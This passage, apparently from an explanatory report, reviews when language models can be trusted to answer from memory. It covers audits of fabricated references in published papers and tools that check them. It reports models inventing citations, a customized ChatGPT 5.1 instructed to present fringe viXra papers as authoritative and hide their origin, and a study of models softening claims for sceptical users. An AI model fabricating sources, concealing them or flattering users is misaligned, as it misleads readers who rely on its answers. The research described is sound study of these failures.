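A consistency check works better on page ranges than on years, because two guessed page ranges will almost never match by luck, but two guessed years easily can. Overshadowing, in which a model confuses an obscure paper with a famous one, is harder to catch because the model may name the same wrong author every time.

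The check can also reject real papers. Models got almost all the authors wrong for the rarely cited papers that Zhong and colleagues tested. If those wrong answers vary, a real but obscure paper will look just like an invented one.

Asking a model to answer only when it is sure has had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues added a sentence to each SimpleQA question that stated how much credit the model would get for declining. When declining earned half the credit of a right answer, all four models did better than they had without the instruction. GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but when it reached 75 or 90 percent, every model would still have scored higher by declining every question.

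Naser's prompts included a similar instruction, but the responses still contained many unmatched references. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in Guo's test, where it named a first author only when it had the right one. Kalai and colleagues hope to encourage this behaviour. However, Guo supplied the titles and did not require complete references.

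## Which tasks can be given to a model without a source to check?

An answer from memory can be worth using even if the model sometimes gets it wrong. What matters is how often the answer contains a serious error, how often people miss that error, and how much damage follows:

expected loss = chance of a serious error × chance that nobody notices × damage

The findings so far suggest four questions for judging a task before giving it to a model with no search tool and no documents:

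1. Do many texts state the content?
2. Can the model work it out from other things it knows?
3. Is a nearly right answer still useful?
4. Can someone find an error cheaply?

Models are more likely to be right about content that is common in their training text or easy to infer. Fewer of their errors are serious when a nearly right answer is acceptable. If errors are easy to detect, checking the output stops them from spreading, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

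A task that a model does badly can be safer to give it than one it does fairly well, if its mistakes are easier to catch. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 40 percent of references wrong and a database search catches 95 percent of the bad ones. Only 2 percent of the references (0.40 × 0.05) are then wrong and unnoticed. If the same model makes an important mistake in 15 percent of its summaries of a debate, and readers notice a third of these mistakes, about 10 percent of the summaries mislead their readers.

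### Six tasks

The table applies the four questions to six common tasks. The answers are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Task | Do many texts state it? | Can the model infer it? | Is a near miss useful? | Are errors cheap to find? | Use from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a settled concept | Yes | Largely | Usually | For an expert, yes; for a beginner, no | Yes |
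| Suggest terms for a literature search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the search turns up little | Yes |
| Summarize a debate | The main positions, yes | In part | In part | No | As a first sketch |
| Name the paper that first showed a result | Only for famous results | Rarely | No | In part | As a lead to follow up |
| Give a number from one study | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes, with the paper at hand | No |
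| Complete a reference list | Only for famous papers | A few fields | Sometimes | Yes, one reference at a time | No |

Naming the paper that first showed a result is hard for a model because it has to recall a particular paper and also rule out earlier ones. It may name a famous later paper instead, much as DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan instead of Yi Tay. A database can confirm that the paper exists but not that it came first.

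Reference lists are risky because they contain many separate facts, and a model can get any of them wrong. If a model invents 5 percent of its references and the errors are independent, the probability that a list of 40 contains at least one invented reference is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. Even if the model invents only 1 percent, the probability is 33 percent.

Demanding citations may also lead to more errors in the references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four chatbots write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models guess when they are required to supply a detail. It also means that dropping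 the requirement doesn't remove the errors, since some appear in the prose instead, where they are harder to find.

### When a field has no single consensus

The table applies only when a consensus exists and the model has learned it. Researchers still disagree, for example, about high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures. The conventional theory of superconductivity, in which vibrations of the material bind electrons into pairs, can't explain why this happens.

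In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to map the disagreement. They started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. The model then scored each paper's abstract from 0 to 5 for its support of each of nine proposed mechanisms. In all, 5,446 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these supported 1.79 on average.

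The answer depended on how the researchers counted. Most of the literature is about copper-based superconductors, so a count of all papers mostly reflects views about those materials. Other materials had different profiles. The balance also shifted when Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to highly cited papers and newer research techniques. Under their formula, a technique introduced 20 years ago counts 37 percent as much as one introduced today. These weights are reasonable, but other weights would be too.

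GPT-5-mini was given the abstracts, so the study doesn't test recall. The researchers had no independent set of correct answers and judged the results partly by whether they matched experts' understanding of the field. But a model trained on the same literature would probably pick up the same imbalance, and a user who asks what physicists believe would not see which materials or decades had shaped the answer. Cheng and colleagues warn that how often a theory appears in the literature doesn't determine whether it is true.

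### When beliefs change

Consensus also changes over time. In the map by Cheng and colleagues, the conventional theory dominated until physicists discovered the copper-based materials in the late 1980s, after which several rival explanations gained support. A model trained only on text from before 1985 would have described the consensus of its time accurately but could not have predicted that it would soon split.

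Further training on newer text may not be enough, because the model has still been trained on the older text. If 5,000 documents state the old view and 50 state the new one, the old view is 100 times as common. It would help if the new documents said explicitly that the old view is wrong, but repetition favours the old answer. Similarly, when Davidson and colleagues trained models on updated versions of invented facts, the models went on accepting the old answers as correct.

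A model's recall is most reliable for beliefs that were settled well before its training text ends and have stayed settled since. A user can often tell whether a question is settled without knowing the answer. The structure of DNA is a safe subject, while the best current treatment for a disease may not be.

### When the question contains a mistake

A model may know a settled fact and still not use it when a question assumes the opposite. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal. In the story, the gravitational-wave detector LIGO had observed a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other.

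The story contains two impossibilities. Neutron stars can't be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole because the signal's frequency would be too low. Only one or two of the models identified the first problem, and none identified the second. The limit on neutron stars is standard physics, so the models had probably learned it. But the prompt asked for a paper, not an assessment, and few texts discuss this mistake. Asking first whether the event is possible would have been a fairer test of what the models had learned.

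### When the supplied source is wrong

Collins and colleagues also showed that supplying a source can make answers worse. They gave a customized version of ChatGPT 5.1 papers from viXra, a website for alternative theories that many physicists reject. Ten papers were about gravitational waves, and ten were about the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. The researchers told the model to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work or reveal where they came from.

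Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question. The customized versions scored close to zero on the fine structure constant and between 0 and 2 on gravitational waves. For example, when asked whether anyone can derive the constant from a deeper law, the customized version said yes and listed derivations based on packed spheres, knots and the golden ratio. The co-authors who are not physicists could not tell good answers from bad ones without help.

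ChatGPT confused fringe material with science on the researchers' instructions, and the version that relied on its training gave the mainstream answers. Collins and colleagues attribute those answers to the dominance of mainstream science in technical writing on the internet. They point out that everyday writing offers no such protection, because prejudice and falsehood are common there. A popular misconception can be repeated as widely as a law of physics. Knowing that a claim is widely repeated therefore helps predict whether a model is likely to recall it, but one needs some other reason to believe it is true.

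### When the user doubts the consensus

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, would abandon a scientific consensus to please a sceptical user. The 135,000 responses covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each question had a neutral version and versions from a concerned user, a mildly doubtful user and a strongly doubtful user.

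None of the models retreated from the consensus when answering single questions about climate. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama used almost three times as many phrases asserting the consensus, Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral hardly changed. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, so a separate judge also compared pairs of Llama's answers. The judge rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

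The results were less reassuring elsewhere. Llama rebutted myths about vaccines slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, it stated basic facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. These changes largely cancelled out, so its overall score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. Qwen became less assertive overall, while Mistral became more assertive.

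Cheon didn't test any of the large models most people use, which may behave differently. For these small models, at least, a good answer to one neutral question is weak evidence about how the model will answer after a long argument. A user who wants to know what researchers believe can avoid the problem by asking neutrally in a new conversation.

### What happens when nobody checks

References are less safe to request from a model than they should be, because many people don't check them even though anyone with a database can. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent said they paste reference records into their papers without checking them.

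*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of the consequences. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

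Some real references also fail such a search, for example because the title is misspelt or the source is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase in the share of unmatched references since language models came into wide use. If 1.0 percent of references had no match before and 1.4 percent have none now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4 percent.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Assuming the trends continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This total is a projection, so the fakes have not all been individually identified.

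The estimate could be too low, because the researchers accepted a title if several papers cited it, even when they found no copy of the work, so a fabricated reference that authors copied from one another would pass. It could also be too high if something other than fabrication made references harder to match after 2022. Language models probably caused much of the increase, since it was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44.

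The fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10 percent of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who checks five references in a paper with only a few unmatched ones will probably find that all five are real.

The names in these references also fit the frequency explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in fabricated references were less likely than usual to match any real researcher. The researchers they did match had published 69 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references. Models seem to combine invented names with the names that appear most often in their training data.

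Editors and moderators caught only some of the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85 percent of those references remained.

### Two audits of published papers

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program flagged 4,104 references with no close match in the databases, and the researchers then searched for the works by hand to confirm individual cases.

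They found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3 percent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.6 percent). The true number is probably higher, because they examined only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also warn that a fabricated reference doesn't prove that an author used AI, since the author may have copied it from another paper or a faulty database.

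For the biomedical audit *Fabricated citations*, published as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million papers for references to works that don't exist. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), such references appeared in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. HealthDay reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were fabricated, and that they appeared in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake.

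In *Is AI Causing a Crisis in Biomedical Research?*, an interview with Lin (2026, in Chinese), Topaz said that review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This matters because doctors' guidelines often rely on reviews. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 percent of the affected papers. Topaz stressed that the audit doesn't establish the cause, and named companies that sell ready-made papers as another likely contributor.

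The two largest audits found very different rates of fabricated references. In late 2025, the Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central papers. Those papers have about 51 references each, so this is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues identified individual fakes and used several filters to avoid false accusations, while Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess, which can include real papers whose titles are wrong beyond recognition. Both audits show a steep rise from about the middle of 2024, and that finding is more secure than either total.

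None of these audits covers papers published after February 2026. The newest models seem to invent far fewer references, and in November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, according to Topaz, so papers written with older models will keep coming out for months after better models arrive.

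### What search changes

A model that can search the web doesn't have to remember a reference, but it still has to find the right record and copy it correctly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* is the most detailed test of this. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for references in BibTeX, a file format that stores each part of a reference in a labelled field.

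With search on, the models got 83.6 percent of the fields right. Most of the errors were omissions (10.1 percent of the fields), and the models invented the content of only 1.8 percent. A missing page number is much less harmful than a false one, because the reader can see that it is missing.

Even with search, the models were more accurate on highly cited papers. They got 93 percent of fields right for these papers, 82 percent for rarely cited ones and 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93 percent for highly cited papers to 41 percent for recent ones. Author accuracy fell only from 97 to 80 percent, but the main scoring checked just the first author's surname. When the researchers required all surnames, author accuracy across all papers fell from 91 to 80 percent.

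Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. This is plausible, since GPT-5 skipped the search for 12 percent of the famous papers. But recent papers are also harder to find because databases and search engines take time to list them. The researchers give this delay as the reason all three models did worse on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025. The overall gap therefore probably reflects both memory and the quality of the search results.

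They then gave the models a tool that fetches a paper's record from publishers' databases. In one version of the test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use it while writing the reference. The table shows the share of fields that were wrong or missing, calculated from the published averages for the two models.

| Field | Errors with web search only | Errors with database records too |
|---|---|---|
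| Issue number | 31% | 12% |
| DOI | 26% | 19% |
| Pages | 25% | 17% |
| Title | 22% | 20% |
| Volume | 21% | 12% |
| Venue | 16% | 16% |
| Year | 15% | 14% |
| First author | 10% | 10% |

The tool helped most with numbers, which a model can't infer and often leaves out. It hardly helped with the authors, venue and year, because when these are wrong, the model has often found the wrong paper, and an accurate record of that paper doesn't correct the mistake.

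Dividing the work into two steps gave better results. The model first wrote a reference using web search. A separate program then looked up the database record, and the model used it to correct the draft. Across all three models, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6 to 91.5 percent, and the share of entirely correct references rose from 51 to 78 percent. The correction step introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8 percent when the models did everything in one step.

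These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same lookup tool to build much of their answer key, although they checked many records against other databases. If the tool and the key share a mistake, a model that copies it is marked correct.

### Letting the database write the reference

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) proposes to avoid copying errors by not having the model copy bibliographic records. The model interprets the user's request, searches DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and selects a paper. It then passes only the paper's database key to another program, which fetches the full record and writes it straight to a file, so the model never types the authors, title or page numbers.

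Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 104 deliberately vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The table shows averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | Database search, model types the reference | Database search, program writes the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
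| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, such as changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Database search prevented these changes even when the model wrote the reference itself, but the model still often left out details such as the DOI or page numbers. Having the program write the reference fixed these omissions too.

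About one reference in six was still to the wrong paper. Szeider attributes this to vague descriptions that fit several papers, and suggests that the model should ask the user which one they mean. The answer key also came from DBLP, so a record fetched from DBLP could only be wrong if the model had chosen the wrong paper. The 82.7 percent therefore mainly measures how well the model identifies papers, which is the part of compiling a reference list that a database can't do alone.

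### Does the work exist?

Checking a reference means confirming that the work exists, that the fields are right, and that the work supports the claim. Confirming existence is the easiest to automate, but it still produces many false alarms because most references are real. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, a tool called CiteAudit is 97.2 percent accurate and checks ten references in about two seconds. Suppose this accuracy applies equally to real and fake references, and 100 out of 10,000 references are fake. The tool would catch about 97 of the fakes but also flag about 277 real references, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

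Sakai and colleagues' program also raised many false alarms. Only 10 percent of the papers it flagged contained a fabricated reference, though the figure rose to 77 percent among papers with at least four flagged references. General-purpose models can be much worse. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 rejected nearly half of all genuine references. A warning is therefore a poor basis for an accusation until a person has checked the references.

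A search result doesn't always prove that a work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay traces a nonexistent work attributed to two real researchers to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. The safest evidence is the work itself, or its page on the publisher's website.

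Even careful people can miss fabricated references. Topaz began the Lancet audit after a chatbot inserted a false reference while polishing a commentary. Topaz had checked the references, but it was the journal's editor who noticed the fake. In a July 2026 interview with National Business Daily, Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, said that existing tools can't always recognize realistic fakes. The Lancet may reject a paper over fabricated references even after accepting it.

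Courts face the same burden when lawyers cite cases that don't exist. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that models with search tools are getting better at checking legal citations, but still make too many errors for such high stakes. It also notes that many legal sources are not freely available, so an automatic checker may fail to find a real case.

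### Are the fields right?

Once the work has been found, checking its bibliographic fields mostly means comparing them with the publisher's record, which a program can do without a language model. The main complication, as with the paper by Kandpal and colleagues, is determining whether the citing author meant the preprint or the published version.

In the references that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the DOI was wrong or missing in 98 percent of cases where the venue was wrong. This pattern suggests that someone with little time can check only the first author, venue and year. If all three match, the reference is unlikely to describe a different paper, and the checker can replace the whole entry with the database record instead of correcting each number by hand.

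### Does the work support the claim?

A reference can be real, with every bibliographic detail correct, and still have nothing to do with the sentence it follows. Someone has to read the work to find this error, because a database lookup won't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues consider such errors more common than fabricated references and harder to detect, but they didn't measure them in their audit.

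The dental exam study by Dhaimade and Henderson offers some evidence from 2026, but it counts unrelated sources and other serious faults together as critically wrong citations, so it gives no separate rate for unsupported claims.

Models may be more useful for this check than for producing the reference. In the study of breast cancer research described earlier, GPT-5 extracted evidence from full papers about as consistently as specialists did. It would be sensible to get the record from a database, then give the model the full text and ask it to quote the passage that supports the claim. The model needs the text because it would otherwise answer from memory. A person can compare the quoted passage with the claim in about a minute.

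A claim can pass all three checks and still be false. The viXra papers that Collins and colleagues used exist, anyone can cite them correctly, and some state that the fine structure constant follows from the golden ratio. Deciding whether to trust such a paper requires knowing how other physicists regard it. On a settled question like this, the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 gave the better answer from memory.
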